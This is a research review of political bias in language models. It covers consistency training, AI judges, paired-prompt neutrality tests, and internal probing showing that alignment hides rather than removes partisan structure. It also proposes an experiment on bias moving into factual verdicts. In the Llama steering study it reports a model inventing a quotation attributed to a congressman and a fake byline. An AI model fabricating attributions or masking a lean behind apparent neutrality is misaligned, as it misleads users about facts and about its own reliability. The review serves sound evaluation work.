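During training, Qwen wrote several answers to each request and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored them. The training then made the better answers in each group more likely. The reward depended on the type of request:

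reward = H(h), for "Tell me how good (or bad) X is"

reward = B(b) × S(s), for "Tell me about X"

Here h is the judge's score for helpfulness, from 0 to 5. The slant score b runs from 1 (as left-wing as the left reference answer) to 5 (as right-wing as the right one), with 3 in the middle. The substance score s runs from 0 to 2, and an answer needs a real conclusion to get 2. The functions H, B and S turn these scores into points:

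| Judge's score | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H (helpfulness) | −4 | −2 | −1 | −0.5 | 1 | 2 |
| B (balance) | – | 1 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| S (substance) | 0 | 1 | 3 | – | – | – |

A balanced answer that reaches a real conclusion scores 4 × 3 = 12 points, while a balanced answer that avoids one scores 4 × 1 = 4. An answer with no substance scores zero, however balanced it is. Because the scores are multiplied, the model can't earn a high reward by being bland and cautious.

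An answer with a moderate slant and a firm conclusion earns 2 × 3 = 6 points, more than a balanced but noncommittal one. This scoring is defensible for long-running disputes such as those on Wikipedia's list. But at ten in the evening, declining to say whether the object was a pistol is the right answer, and a judge might well score it as noncommittal. The instructions accept qualified conclusions, so "the videos don't settle it" could still earn full marks. Phan and colleagues didn't test any breaking news.

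The training raised Qwen's sentiment consistency from 20.9% to 61.5% and its helpfulness consistency from 51.6% to 95.1%, both higher than any commercial model in the comparison. Two of the test's five phrasings closely resemble the training requests, which may have raised the scores. But the gains also appeared with the other three phrasings, and Qwen rose from 82% to 98% on Anthropic's separate set of paired political requests.

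The training also had effects beyond politics. The researchers had Qwen choose between outcomes for different groups of people and used its choices to calculate the value it assigned to their lives. Before training, the values for non-white groups differed from the value for white people by an average factor of about 38. Afterwards, the average factor was still about 3.

Qwen's policy preferences also moved towards the middle, from −8.1 to −5.0 on a scale where Joe Biden is at −9.4 and Donald Trump at +9.7. But a model's stated preferences can be a poor guide to how evenly it writes. Grok 4.3 was nearer the middle than any other model, at +3.0, but had the lowest sentiment consistency of the commercial models.

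### AI judges and AI-written reference answers

Language models did nearly all the measuring in this study. Gemini wrote the reference answers and did the scoring during training, and GPT-5.5 scored the final test. When the researchers repeated the test with three other judges, Qwen still improved. Its sentiment consistency was 17% to 23% before training and 45% to 62% after, depending on the judge.

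The order of the commercial models is much less secure. GPT-5.5's sentiment score ranged from 26.8% with Gemini as the judge to 41.7% with Claude. Among the six commercial models in this check, GPT-5.5 ranked first on the average of the two measures when it judged itself and fourth with each of the other three judges. The gaps are small enough that this may be chance, and too small to support a ranking. Comparing the judges also wouldn't reveal any political lean that all four share.

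Another problem is that the two reference answers may not be equally far from the centre. Suppose that on some scale a truly even answer is at 0, Gemini's left-wing answer is at −3 and its right-wing answer is at +1. The midpoint is then −1, so the training rewards a mild left-wing slant as perfect balance. The check on the reference answers showed only that the two differed. Phan and colleagues acknowledge that a lopsided pair would pass its slant on to the model, and suggest testing reference answers that people have written and labelled.

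### Whether the pairs are real counterparts

The test assumes that a fair model would treat both members of a pair alike. That is reasonable for regulation and deregulation, which are opposite answers to one question, but less so for Obama and Reagan. Although both served two terms, they faced different problems and have different records, so an honest case against one could be longer, better documented or more serious than the case against the other.

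Islam and Christianity are harder still to compare. Both are world religions with scriptures, clergy and histories of violence, so an outright refusal to criticise only one of them needs a justification. But they differ in doctrine and in the laws made in their names, and in the United States Christianity is the majority religion while Islam is a small minority religion that has faced hostility. For that reason, a model might take extra care to distinguish Muslims from Islam. Critics could answer that the user asked about ideas, and that Christians are a vulnerable minority in many other countries. Comparing the two responses reveals the difference in treatment but can't show which view is right. Islam also isn't left-wing in any ordinary sense, and the researchers use the labels left and right only to build comparisons.

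Other pairs barely match. "Tell me how bad systemic racism is" is about something bad by definition, but it is paired with a prompt about rugged individualism, a trait many people admire. Another pair matches affirmative action, which is a policy, with meritocracy, which is an ideal.

The difficulty can be written as a simple sum:

difference between two answers = difference the evidence supports + difference due to bias

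The test measures the total difference between paired answers and treats all of it as bias. If the evidence supports a difference, giving identical answers is biased. Averaging over 50 pairs doesn't fix this, because the score counts asymmetry in either direction, so legitimate differences don't cancel out. A score of 100% may therefore not be desirable. Comparisons between models, and between Qwen before and after training, are safer because every model faces the same pairs.

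An honest answer about how deadly right-wing terrorism has been should differ from one about left-wing terrorism, because the death tolls differ. According to the Cato Institute's *Politically Motivated Killers*, terrorists murdered 3,577 people on US soil between 1975 and 2025. Right-wing attackers were responsible for 10% of the deaths and left-wing attackers for 2%. Islamists were responsible for 87%, including the deaths on 11 September 2001.

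A writer can slant a comparison of left-wing and right-wing violence using only accurate figures. In Lawfare, analysts who had studied attacks for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, reported that left-wing incidents rose from a low baseline in the first half of 2025, while right-wing terrorism fell considerably. Two sentences could therefore both be accurate in the summer of 2025: "Right-wing terrorists have killed about five times as many people as left-wing ones since 1975" and "left-wing attacks are rising while right-wing attacks are falling." The first is about deaths over half a century, and the second is about incidents over six months. Critics of the Lawfare finding objected that the numbers were small and that analysts disagree about which incidents to count. A chatbot that gave every user the same one of these sentences would favour one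 side, even though the sentence was accurate.

### The words in the question

The framing can also come from the user. In *Framing the Narrative*, Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) tested seven openly available models and three closed ones on ten contentious topics in the United States, Britain and Australia. They wrote matching versions of each question that differed only in contested terms, such as "undocumented migrants" and "illegal immigrants". Other questions contained a political premise, for example that immigration strains public services or that it helps the economy. The models answered on a five-point scale and in free text, and three language models scored the free text.

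Every model moved towards the side whose words the question used. Across all ten, the average gap between the two versions of a question was 0.74 points for contested terms and 1.14 for premises. Changing only the terms reversed which side the model supported in 16.9% of matched pairs for the seven open models and 4.2% for the closed ones. Among the closed models, GPT-6 Luna reversed its position in 20.9% of pairs on the five-point questions, while Claude Haiku 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite each did so in at most 0.9%. Contested terms mattered most for the war in Gaza and gun control, and least for immigration.

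The researchers also gave nine of the models short descriptions of the user and analysed the answers from eight of them. The answers for liberals and conservatives differed by 0.61 to 1.48 points, far more than answers differed by users' race, gender, age or education.

These results are more reliable than most scores from AI judges, because people who rated 200 of the free-text answers agreed with the judges 80.5% of the time about which side an answer took. The reversal rate is less certain, ranging from 7.8% to 20.5% for free text from the open models, depending on the judge. Some shifts may also be legitimate, since "illegal immigrants" implies something about the people that "undocumented migrants" does not, and a question about strained services reasonably leads to an answer about them.

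The study concerns positions on policy, so it is only indirect evidence about factual verdicts. If the effect carries over, a user who asks about "the gunman" and one who asks about "the victim" could get answers that lean in opposite directions. If a model mirrored both users equally, each would get a slanted account, but the model would favour neither party overall, and a test that used only neutral wording would not detect the slant.

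### Which attacks models call terrorism

A single noun can amount to a verdict, as "terrorism" did when the homeland security secretary applied it to Renee Good. In a 2025 working paper, *The misclassification of terrorism in large language models*, Huff and Lucas studied when models use the label. According to Phan and colleagues' summary, models classified hypothetical incidents as terrorism more readily when the perpetrator was Muslim or right-wing than when the perpetrator was Christian or left-wing.

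People have similar habits. Huff and Kertzer (2017), in *People are more likely to describe a violent event as terrorism*, surveyed people about different kinds of attack. Respondents were more likely to call an attack terrorism if it was a bombing rather than a hostage-taking, if the attacker wanted to change policy rather than had a personal dispute, and if the perpetrator was Muslim. Most definitions of terrorism require a political aim, so a policy goal is a sound reason to use the word, but the attacker's religion is not. Models may have picked up both habits from human writing, though neither study traces their origin.

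The result for models doesn't fit a simple left-wing lean, because a test built on the Center for AI Safety's labels would count harsher treatment of right-wing attackers as favouring the left and harsher treatment of Muslim attackers as favouring the right. The harsher treatment of Muslim attackers also contrasts with the example in which GPT-5.5 was gentler on Islam than on Christianity, so a model can apparently avoid criticising a religion and still readily cast suspicion on its followers.

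*Auditing demographic bias in AI-based emergency police dispatch* (2026) found such a reversal within one study. It gave eleven models descriptions of incidents, with and without signs that the person involved was Muslim, and compared the police responses they recommended. When someone had left a bag near a subway station, the signs led nine of the models to recommend a stronger response in English, and eight in Mandarin Chinese. When someone was loitering near a monument, the signs led a few models, including Claude and DeepSeek, to recommend a much weaker response. Averaging the two scenarios could make a model look fair even though the signs had changed its recommendation in both.

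## Whether neutrality training moves bias into factual answers

A chatbot can decline to say whether the invented shooting was justified and still be too quick to believe the mayor about the phone. According to the displacement hypothesis, neutrality training caused that bias. Testing this requires comparing the same model with and without neutrality training to see whether the training makes its factual answers lean further to one side. No published study appears to make that comparison. Several cover parts of it, but other explanations fit their results at least as well.

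### Three explanations for one lean

A chatbot could give no political opinions and still be slightly more likely to rate claims as true when they help the left than when they help the right, even if the claims are equally well supported.

If displacement is the cause, neutrality training created or enlarged this lean. Training might penalise stated opinions but not slanted verdicts, so a model that already had a lean would keep expressing it in its verdicts. That would explain why a factual lean persists, but not why it grows, because nothing in the training rewards it. Growth is easier to explain if the people or models that judge neutrality share the lean. They would then mark some slanted factual answers as neutral, and the training would reward the slant.

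Another possible explanation is that the factual lean existed before neutrality training, which removed only the visible opinions. A user could not tell this apart from displacement, but if it is correct, the lean in factual answers should be the same before and after the training. A developer could reduce the factual lean by dropping or changing the neutrality training if displacement caused it, but otherwise dropping the training would only bring back the opinions.

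The lean could also come from retrieval rather than training, for instance if a chatbot's searches return more left-leaning fake local news sites than right-leaning ones. If so, the lean should change with the pages retrieved, disappear when those pages are balanced, and be similar in differently trained models given the same pages.

All three could be partly true of one chatbot. General training could also produce a political lean, even if the neutrality data had no effect. A study that finds more bias after training therefore doesn't establish displacement unless it isolates the effect of the neutrality data.

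### One model before and after training

*The Neutral Mask* (Tam, 2026), a paper by a political scientist at Vanderbilt University, gives the closest look inside a model. It compares two versions of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta. The base version had only been through pretraining, while the Instruct version had also been through later alignment training.

As Llama processes text, each of its 32 layers represents the text as a list of 4,096 numbers. For a companion paper, Tam (2026), in *The Amplifying Mirror*, ran 190,491 tweets from members of Congress through the Instruct version and looked for a weighting of these numbers that separated Republicans' tweets from Democrats'. The result is a direction inside the model, and any text gets a score along it:

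score = h · w

Here h is the list of numbers for the text and w is the list of weights. A higher score means the text is more like Republicans' tweets. At layer 18, this score ranked a random Republican tweet above a random Democratic one about 93.5% of the time. When Tam asked the model which party a tweet came from, it was right only 64.4% of the time, so the model held more information about party than its answers reflected.

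Tam then gave both versions 84 unfinished sentences, such as "Abortion access in America should be…". Most were about politics, history or science, and a few were about everyday matters such as cooking a steak.

| | Base version | Instruct version |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest score | −0.500 | −0.011 |
| Highest score | 1.253 | 0.388 |
| Range | 1.753 | 0.399 |
| Standard deviation | 0.235 | 0.07 |

After alignment training, the range was less than a quarter as wide. The base version wrote that abortion access should be "a right, not a privilege" and that Medicare for All would be "a disaster for the American people", while the Instruct version described the policy or listed arguments on each side.

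To see what lay behind the scores, Tam used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's internal numbers into thousands of features, only a few of which are active at once. Among the features that best distinguished the parties, Tam identified five with recognisable political content, such as attacks on Joe Biden or progressive advocacy. These five were active only sporadically in the base version, so their drop to zero on all 84 prompts in the Instruct version was modest. In the base version, the social justice advocacy feature was active for six prompts, including ones about healthy breakfasts and buying a car.

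Finally, Tam tried steering, which adds a chosen direction to the model's internal numbers while it writes. The test covered 12 prompts and five steering strengths. With the anti-Biden feature added, the base version wrote that federal diversity programmes were "a joke", while the Instruct version still described the programmes' aims. Tam concludes that alignment training leaves the partisan structure in place but cuts its connection to the output.

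The companion paper shows that "cuts" is too strong. In that paper, Tam changed the Instruct version's text by steering it along the whole partisan direction. The model called Medicare for All "a nightmare for taxpayers" when pushed to the right, and more equitable and effective when pushed to the left. The pushes in the later experiment may just have been too weak, since adding a single feature at full strength moved the partisan score by at most about 1.5 points, compared with 12 for the whole direction. The partisan structure could evidently still affect the output, which is why Tam describes the model's neutrality as fragile.

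These results support the view that alignment training hides a model's partisan structure without removing it, which fits the explanation that the lean existed before training. They don't show bias moving into factual answers, because Tam didn't measure such answers before and after training. The average score rose slightly, from 0.101 to 0.169, on the Republican side of the scale. But Tam traces most of this to the tweets used to build the autoencoder and some of it to formal writing with numbered points. Such writing was more common in Republicans' tweets, so formatting can affect a partisan score.

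The closest thing to a partisan factual error in this work is a set of invented quotations. When Tam steered the Instruct version to the right on Medicare for All, it attributed a warning about a 20–30% tax increase to the Republican congressman Mo Brooks. Tam could find no such statement. A chatbot that did this unprompted would be presenting partisan misinformation as fact. However, Tam steered the model deliberately, and the companion paper has no matching test of the base version. The model also invented a newspaper byline when Tam removed the partisan direction, so partisan steering can't be the only cause of the fabrication.

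Other limits matter as much. The study tested only one small model from 2024, Llama 3.1 8B, and no prompt asked whether a news claim was true. Tam fitted the partisan direction to the Instruct version and warns that the base version's scores can't be read as left or right. Alignment training also changed far more than how the model handles politics. On a typical prompt, only 28% of the active features were the same in both versions, so part of the narrowing may come from the switch from continuing text to answering requests.

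### Leans in the training data and in base models

If models leaned politically before neutrality training, the lean should be visible in their training data and in how base models behave. In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) sampled documents from the training data of three open model families, OLMo 3, Falcon 2 and Pythia, and used language models to classify each document as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral.

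| Training data | Left-leaning | Right-leaning | Left-leaning documents per right-leaning one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining (four datasets) | 3.1–4.5% | 1.4–2.2% | 1.7–2.6 |
| Example conversations (OLMo 3) | 2.3% | 0.4% | 6.3 |
| Preferred and rejected answers (OLMo 3) | 1.9% | 0.4% | 4.5 |

In a test on human-labelled articles, the classifier missed left-leaning articles more often than right-leaning ones, so the real imbalance may be larger.

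The researchers also asked the models about 239 policy statements from European voting advice websites. Across eight policy areas, the models' positions correlated closely with those in their training data (0.88 on average). OLMo 3's base version already leaned the same way as the later versions, which supports the view that the lean comes before any neutrality training. However, the data used in later training had less political content but a stronger slant, so that training may have added to the lean.

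The correlation is weaker evidence about causes than its size suggests. Each figure is based on only eight policy areas, and the positions in the pretraining datasets were so similar (their average correlation with each other was 0.96) that almost any of the datasets would have predicted the models' answers well. Ceron and colleagues accordingly present the link as an association. Their result does agree with *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems* (2025), which found that base models' policy recommendations for the United States mostly leaned left, but generally less than chat models' did.

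A study of international disputes suggests the opposite. In *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, Bladon and Bent (2026) tested base and chat versions of seven small models, each from a different developer. They wrote 79 scenarios about two countries, such as one shooting down the other's military aircraft in its airspace, and asked the models which country had acted more justifiably. They also swapped the countries' roles and asked which had acted less justifiably, to separate real preferences from habits such as choosing whichever country came first.

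Six of the seven base versions were close to neutral. After training, all three Western developers' models moved against China, and three of the four Chinese developers' models moved towards it. Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 changed most, from roughly even odds to about 18 to 1 in China's favour. Six of the seven model families fit this pattern, but that could still be chance (p = 0.125), and only Qwen ended up clearly pro-China.

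Bladon and Bent conclude that later training creates this bias, though they accept that base models may have had preferences their questions didn't bring out. Tam's results make that more plausible, since a model can contain partisan information that its answers don't show. The training Bladon and Bent studied wasn't specifically for neutrality, and the new bias appeared in open judgements about who was justified. Displacement would mean that bias disappeared from such judgements and appeared in factual answers.

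### Training for truth

In an older study, *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024) tested the reverse, whether training for truth affects political bias. They trained reward models to recognise true statements and then measured the models' political bias. Reward models score possible answers so that a developer can train a chatbot towards the high-scoring ones.

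Researchers trained Pythia models of three sizes as reward models on each of four sets of true and false statements, covering science, facts from Wikipedia, common misconceptions and everyday knowledge. The twelve resulting kinds of reward model then scored 13,855 pairs of left-leaning and right-leaning statements on the same topics. Eleven of the twelve gave left-leaning statements higher scores on average, and the gap was usually wider in larger models.

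The researchers tested two explanations for the lean. The first was that the training sets contained political material. They found at most about 2% in any set, and the lean appeared even though they removed it before training. The second was that false statements and right-leaning statements shared a stylistic feature, such as more negatives. A simple model that learned only from short runs of words showed a similar lean on the everyday facts, but not on the other three sets.

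The truth-trained models leaned left much more on labour unions than on climate change, and they leaned right on the death penalty and slightly right on taxation. This pattern doesn't fit well with the explanation that the left-leaning statements were closer to the truth, though that could apply to climate change. The test may also have contributed to the models' lean, since GPT-3.5 wrote the statements and could have made one side's more convincing.

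Another possibility is that the lean came from Pythia, on which all twelve were built. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) supports this indirectly. It found systematic differences in values between reward models built on Llama and on Google's Gemma, and traced them to the pretrained versions. The differences persisted in reward models trained for the study with the source and amount of data held constant. The study didn't repeat the truthfulness experiment, so the cause of the 2024 result is still uncertain.

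That result is sometimes relevant to arguments about whether a model can be both truthful and neutral, but it isn't evidence of displacement. Fulay and colleagues trained reward models on facts and tested them on political statements, while a test of displacement would train a model for neutrality and check its factual answers. They also had no measurement from before the training, because a base model doesn't produce reward scores. Users don't interact with reward models directly, so a small political lean in one might have little effect on the chatbot it helps to train.

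### Verdicts under different training recipes

One study, *From Leniency to Suspicion* (AlDahoul and Zaki, 2026), compared models' factual verdicts before and after training. AlDahoul and Zaki asked models whether claims that PolitiFact had already checked were true or false. They attached each claim to an invented social media user and varied details such as the user's job and party, so the facts could not explain a verdict that changed with those details.

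The main part of the study compared claims from people with different jobs. Training with Tülu 3, an open recipe, made two models treat claims from people such as line cooks as slightly less credible than the same claims from people such as accountants. Meta's own training, which started from the same base model as one of the two, didn't have this effect. The effect was under one percentage point, but it appeared again in one of the models with new sets of claims.

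AlDahoul and Zaki then looked inside that model, OLMo 2 32B. Training had barely changed how it represented the user's job, but had reversed the effect of that representation on the verdict. A lower-status job pushed the answer slightly towards "true" in the base version and slightly towards "false" after training. Displacement would require a similar change with politics, with training leaving a partisan distinction in place but giving it a new effect on factual answers. The researchers searched 866,138 training conversations for the cause of the reversal and couldn't find one, so a change like this may be hard to predict from the data.

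They also ran a secondary test with party labels on 552 claims with no political content. The shifts below apply to a model that is nearly undecided about the claim.

| Model | Starting point and training | Party that the model came to doubt more, relative to the other | Approximate shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | Llama base, Meta's training | Republicans | 0.8 percentage points |
| Tülu 3 70B | Llama base, Tülu 3 recipe | Republicans | 2.6 percentage points |
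| OLMo 2 32B | OLMo base, recipe based on Tülu 3 | Democrats | 1.0 percentage points |

The two models built on Llama shifted the same way under different training recipes, while OLMo 2 shifted the other way under a recipe closely related to Tülu 3's. The direction of the shift therefore seems to depend on the base model, and its size partly on the training. This is the most direct evidence that later training can change how party affects a factual verdict. It falls well short of showing that neutrality training moves bias into factual answers, because the recipes differed in many ways besides any neutrality data, and the models had no web pages to read. The claims were also old enough to have appeared in pretraining, and they favoured neither party.

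### Training with editorial labels

Two studies from 2026 trained models specifically for even-handedness. Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, tested whether a model could learn to be even-handed from slanted examples if each one was labeled with its slant. They had Claude answer political requests using four editorial positions, ranging from strongly progressive to strongly conservative. They then trained copies of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on these answers, some with correct labels for each answer's position, some with shuffled labels, and some with no labels.

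At test time, the researchers asked for "unbiased" answers to 1,350 new pairs of requests from opposing sides, and another Claude model graded them.

| Version of Llama | Even-handedness |
|---|---|
| No slanted training | 82.0% |
| Slanted training, no labels | 49.8% |
| Slanted training, shuffled labels | 49.4% |
| Slanted training, correct labels | 64.8% |

Correct labels prevented about half of the damage from slanted training. The untrained copy was still the most even-handed, though it refused more often. The copies with correct labels still adapted to whichever label the researchers gave them, so they had learned when to be slanted as well as when to be even-handed. As in Tam's study, neutral output came from a model that could still produce partisan text. Harris and colleagues treat the results as directional because related Claude models wrote and graded the answers.

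The team measured accuracy only in a separate experiment on one-digit addition, so its results don't show whether the even-handed copies also gave less biased verdicts on political facts.

In the other study, consistency training by Phan and colleagues improved Qwen's covert-bias scores. It also narrowed the gaps in how Qwen valued the lives of people with different political orientations. Relative to moderates, the typical gap fell from a factor of about 28 to about 5. If suppressing bias in one place always pushed it somewhere less visible, the bias in these valuations could have grown, but it shrank. However, valuing lives differs greatly from giving a factual verdict about a pistol, and the study didn't test factual accuracy.

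### An experiment that could separate the explanations

AlDahoul and Zaki call retraining with and without the suspected data the decisive test for their job effect, and leave it for future work. The same approach would suit displacement:

1. Take one base model and give three copies the same general training. Give one of them neutrality data as well, and another an equal amount of non-political data, to control for the effect of extra training.
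2. Check that the neutrality data worked. If that copy gives as many political opinions as the others, there is nothing to displace.
3. Collect contested claims from news after the model's knowledge cutoff, with equal numbers that would help the left and the right. Save the web pages available at the time, and give every copy the same pages with live search switched off.
4. Ask each copy how likely each claim is to be true.

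A simple measure of lean is then:

lean = average probability for claims that help the right − average probability for claims that help the left

A negative lean means that a copy more readily believes claims that help the left. With invented figures in percentage points, each explanation would produce a different pattern:

| Explanation | General training only | With non-political data | With neutrality data |
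|---|---|---|---|
| Displacement | −1 | −1 | −7 |
| The lean was there before | −7 | −7 | −7 |
| Side effect of extra training | −1 | −7 | −7 |
| Neutrality training reduces factual bias | −7 | −7 | −2 |
| Retrieval, with balanced pages | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieval, with pages from an ordinary search | −7 | −7 | −7 |

The last row looks the same as the row for an earlier lean, so the researchers would need to run the test with both kinds of page. They should also hide the names of the outlets. *On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models* (2025) cites research in which models rated left-leaning outlets as more credible than right-leaning ones. If a lean disappeared when the names were hidden, it would come from the model's trust in certain sources, even though it showed up only during retrieval. Testing the base model too would show whether an earlier lean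 came from pretraining or from general training.

Every copy sees the same claims, so a difference between copies can't come from one side having better evidence. But showing that a change made the model worse requires comparable evidence on both sides. If the claims that helped the left were 7 points more likely to be true, moving from −1 to −7 would be an improvement.

A copy could also reach zero lean by answering 50% to everything, which would make it useless, so the researchers would have to report how well each copy separates true claims from false ones. When AlDahoul and Zaki tried to adjust for changes in this ability, the adjustment produced an apparent job effect in one model. They recommend reporting the unadjusted change first. They also found that training could change a model's response to an emoji of the user's favourite colour by as much as the job effect, so a test should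 include irrelevant details to measure how much of the change is noise.

The hardest part would probably be finding enough claims. Suppose two copies' probabilities for the same claim differ with a standard deviation of 20 points for reasons unrelated to politics. A study would then need about 250 claims on each side to have an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point change in lean at the usual 5% significance level. It would need about 6,300 to detect a 1-point change, which is still larger than the job effect. Computing power is less of an obstacle. AlDahoul and Zaki used about 30 hours of graphics processor time for all their tests of open models, and Phan and colleagues needed only about 1,000 training prompts.

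An easier first test would be to give Qwen the same claims and pages before and after its consistency training. If its lean increased, that would be the first direct evidence for displacement. No change would be less informative, because that training also penalised slanted framing, and displacement seems more likely when training discourages only stated opinions.

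## What current tests of political neutrality measure

An experiment on displacement would need a measure of partisan lean in factual answers about new events. Most of the best-known tests of political neutrality instead measure qualities such as whether a chatbot helps both sides equally or satisfies people who disagree with each other.

### Anthropic's Paired Prompts

Anthropic has assessed political bias in each of its models since February 2025, and that November it published an automated version of its test. Anthropic gives a model 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 mostly American topics. The two requests in a pair concern the same topic but come from opposing sides, and the tasks range from persuasive essays to funny stories. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then grades the answers on three measures:

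- **Even-handedness**, the main one, is whether both requests get help of similar depth and with similarly strong evidence. Three detailed paragraphs for one side and a few bullet points for the other would score badly.
- **Opposing perspectives** is whether an answer acknowledges the other side's case.
- **Refusals** is whether the model declines to help.

In November 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97% on even-handedness, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%. GPT-5 scored 89% and Llama 4 66%. Models with similar even-handedness scores differed more on the other measures. For example, Opus 4.1 acknowledged opposing views in 46% of its answers and Grok 4 in 34%.

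The newest even-handedness score is 99%, for Claude Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5. Anthropic published it in a post about the midterms on 14 October 2026, according to *Anthropic's 99% Even-Handedness Score and a 36-Pair Mirror-Prompt Test Beside It* (2026) by The Stochastic Parrot, a machine-run site. The site could not find the number of pairs, the grader or the margin of error for the new scores. It also ran 36 mirror-prompt pairs of its own with a judge from outside Anthropic, which rated Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 even-handed on 34 to 36 of them. A result of 34 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 82% to 98%, so this test is too small to confirm or contradict the 99%.

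A test on which models score 99% can no longer show much improvement, and such a high score doesn't prove that the models have almost no slant. On the Center for AI Safety's test of covert bias, Claude Opus 4.7 scored only 39% for symmetrical rhetoric. That was an older model, but the wide gap suggests that the two tests set very different standards. Anthropic acknowledges that its standard is a compromise, since fewer models would count as even-handed if it added more dimensions.

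Claude might favour its own model family when it grades Claude's answers. When Anthropic had GPT-5 grade a sample of the same answers, it agreed with Claude Sonnet 4.5 about even-handedness 92% of the time. Human graders in a similar exercise agreed only 85% of the time. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* describes disagreements in which Claude was the stricter grader, for instance because one side's answer was noticeably less persuasive. These results show little sign of favouritism, although the graders could share a political bias, as in the covert-bias test.

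For breaking news, the more important gap is that these tests don't measure factual accuracy. Suppose a tester requested a pair of essays, one arguing that the officer fired in self-defence and the other that he killed an unarmed man. A model that invented one convincing witness for each essay could pass as even-handed. Once the photograph from the evidence bag showed a pistol, the essay claiming the man was unarmed should have weaker evidence, but a grader looking for similar strength might mark the pair down for the difference.

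Anthropic tests accuracy separately from even-handedness. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports that, on factual questions answered from memory, Mythos 5.1 abstained less often than Mythos 5 and gave more correct and more incorrect answers. Separate scores for accuracy and even-handedness can't show which party the incorrect answers helped.

### OpenAI's five axes

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a test with about 500 questions on 100 topics. OpenAI wrote five versions of a question for each topic, ranging from liberal and emotionally charged, through neutral, to conservative and emotionally charged. On immigration, the neutral version is about the border's role in security, humanitarian concerns and the economy. The charged conservative version begins "Our country is being invaded".

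GPT-5 grades the answers on five axes. The examples in the last column apply them to the invented shooting.

| Axis | What counts as bias | Example |
|---|---|---|
| User invalidation | Dismissing the user's view in political terms, beyond factual disagreement | Putting a user's word "gunman" in scare quotes |
| User escalation | Repeating and amplifying the user's stance | Calling the shooting an "execution" because the user is angry |
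| Personal political expression | Presenting a political opinion as the model's own | "I think the officer was right" |
| Asymmetric coverage | Emphasising one view where several are legitimate | Giving only the case against federal arrests in the city |
| Political refusals | Declining to engage without a valid reason | Refusing to discuss the shooting |

The grader combines these into a score from 0 to 1, where lower is better. The older models o3 and GPT-4o scored 0.138 and 0.107. OpenAI reported that its GPT-5 models reduced bias by about 30%, which would mean a score of roughly 0.097 relative to o3 or 0.075 relative to GPT-4o. Even the reference answers that OpenAI wrote as models of objectivity didn't score zero, so some of the remaining score may reflect strict grading.

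The models did well on neutral questions and worse on charged ones, and charged liberal questions affected them more than charged conservative ones. Most of the remaining bias consisted of personal opinions, uneven coverage or escalation.

OpenAI also applied the method to a sample of real ChatGPT traffic and estimated that less than 0.01% of all responses showed signs of political bias. Even a rate this low could mean as many as 100,000 biased answers in every billion. The estimate also doesn't give the rate among political answers, because the total includes recipes, computer code and everything else people ask about.

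OpenAI excluded web search from its test because retrieval and source selection involve separate systems. This helps isolate the model's own behaviour, but it also leaves out most of what matters for breaking news.

None of the five axes measures whether a factual statement is correct. Asymmetric coverage comes closest, but it applies only where several legitimate viewpoints exist, so the grader must first decide whether that is true of the dispute about the pistol. A grader that wrongly treated the matter as settled could pass an answer that gave only the mayor's account.

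### Slant that people perceive

The political scientists Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall used human raters instead of AI graders. They put 30 political questions to 24 models from eight companies and had more than 10,000 Americans rate the slant of the answers (Harrison 2025, *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics*).

On 18 of the 30 questions, raters saw nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning. Republicans perceived a stronger slant, but Democrats perceived one too, so the result is unlikely to reflect only conservative suspicion of technology companies. OpenAI's models had the strongest perceived slant, four times that of Google's, and xAI's had the second strongest. In one answer that raters considered left-leaning, an Alibaba model argued for abolishing the death penalty without mentioning victims' families or deterrence.

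When the researchers told models to be neutral, raters found the answers less slanted and better, and were more inclined to trust them. This suggests that a developer can reduce perceived slant with little effort.

However, raters were judging how an answer seemed to them, and Hall accepts that people may consider a factually wrong answer neutral or a correct one slanted. He thinks people might also perceive bias in a chatbot that adopts the tone of sticking to the facts. If the evidence photograph shows a pistol, a rater who hasn't heard about the photograph might well call the sentence "It was a pistol" right-leaning.

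### Equal approval from opposing sides

Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, turn people's ratings into a definition of neutrality. On a question of values, they consider an answer neutral if it wins as much approval as possible from people on opposing sides while keeping the two sides' approval equal. They call this maximum equal approval:

y* = the answer y in P(x) with the smallest |s₁(x, y) − s₂(x, y)|

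Here x is the user's question, and s₁ and s₂ are the two sides' average approval of an answer, from 0 to 1. P(x) is the Pareto frontier, the set of answers that can't be improved for one side without becoming worse for the other. Without the restriction to P(x), an answer that both sides hated equally would count as perfectly neutral.

The team, based mainly at Berkeley, tested the definition on 20 divisive American issues, including abortion and gun control. They adapted 200 questions from Reddit posts and collected eight answers to each. Five models each gave a default answer. GPT-5.4 wrote the other three, which were one answer for each side and a balanced answer with a short paragraph from each side and a closing sentence about trade-offs. Each of the 7,434 participants gave their own position on four issues and rated one answer per issue without knowing which model had written it.

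| Answer | Approval from the conservative side | Approval from the liberal side | Issues on which it came closest to maximum equal approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT, balanced | 0.68 | 0.69 | 60% |
| Gemini, default | 0.62 | 0.69 | 15% |
| GPT, default | 0.60 | 0.72 | 15% |
| Claude, default | 0.64 | 0.70 | 10% |
| Llama, default | 0.59 | 0.70 | 0% |
| Grok, default | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0% |
| GPT, conservative | 0.74 | 0.48 | 0% |
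| GPT, liberal | 0.47 | 0.75 | 0% |

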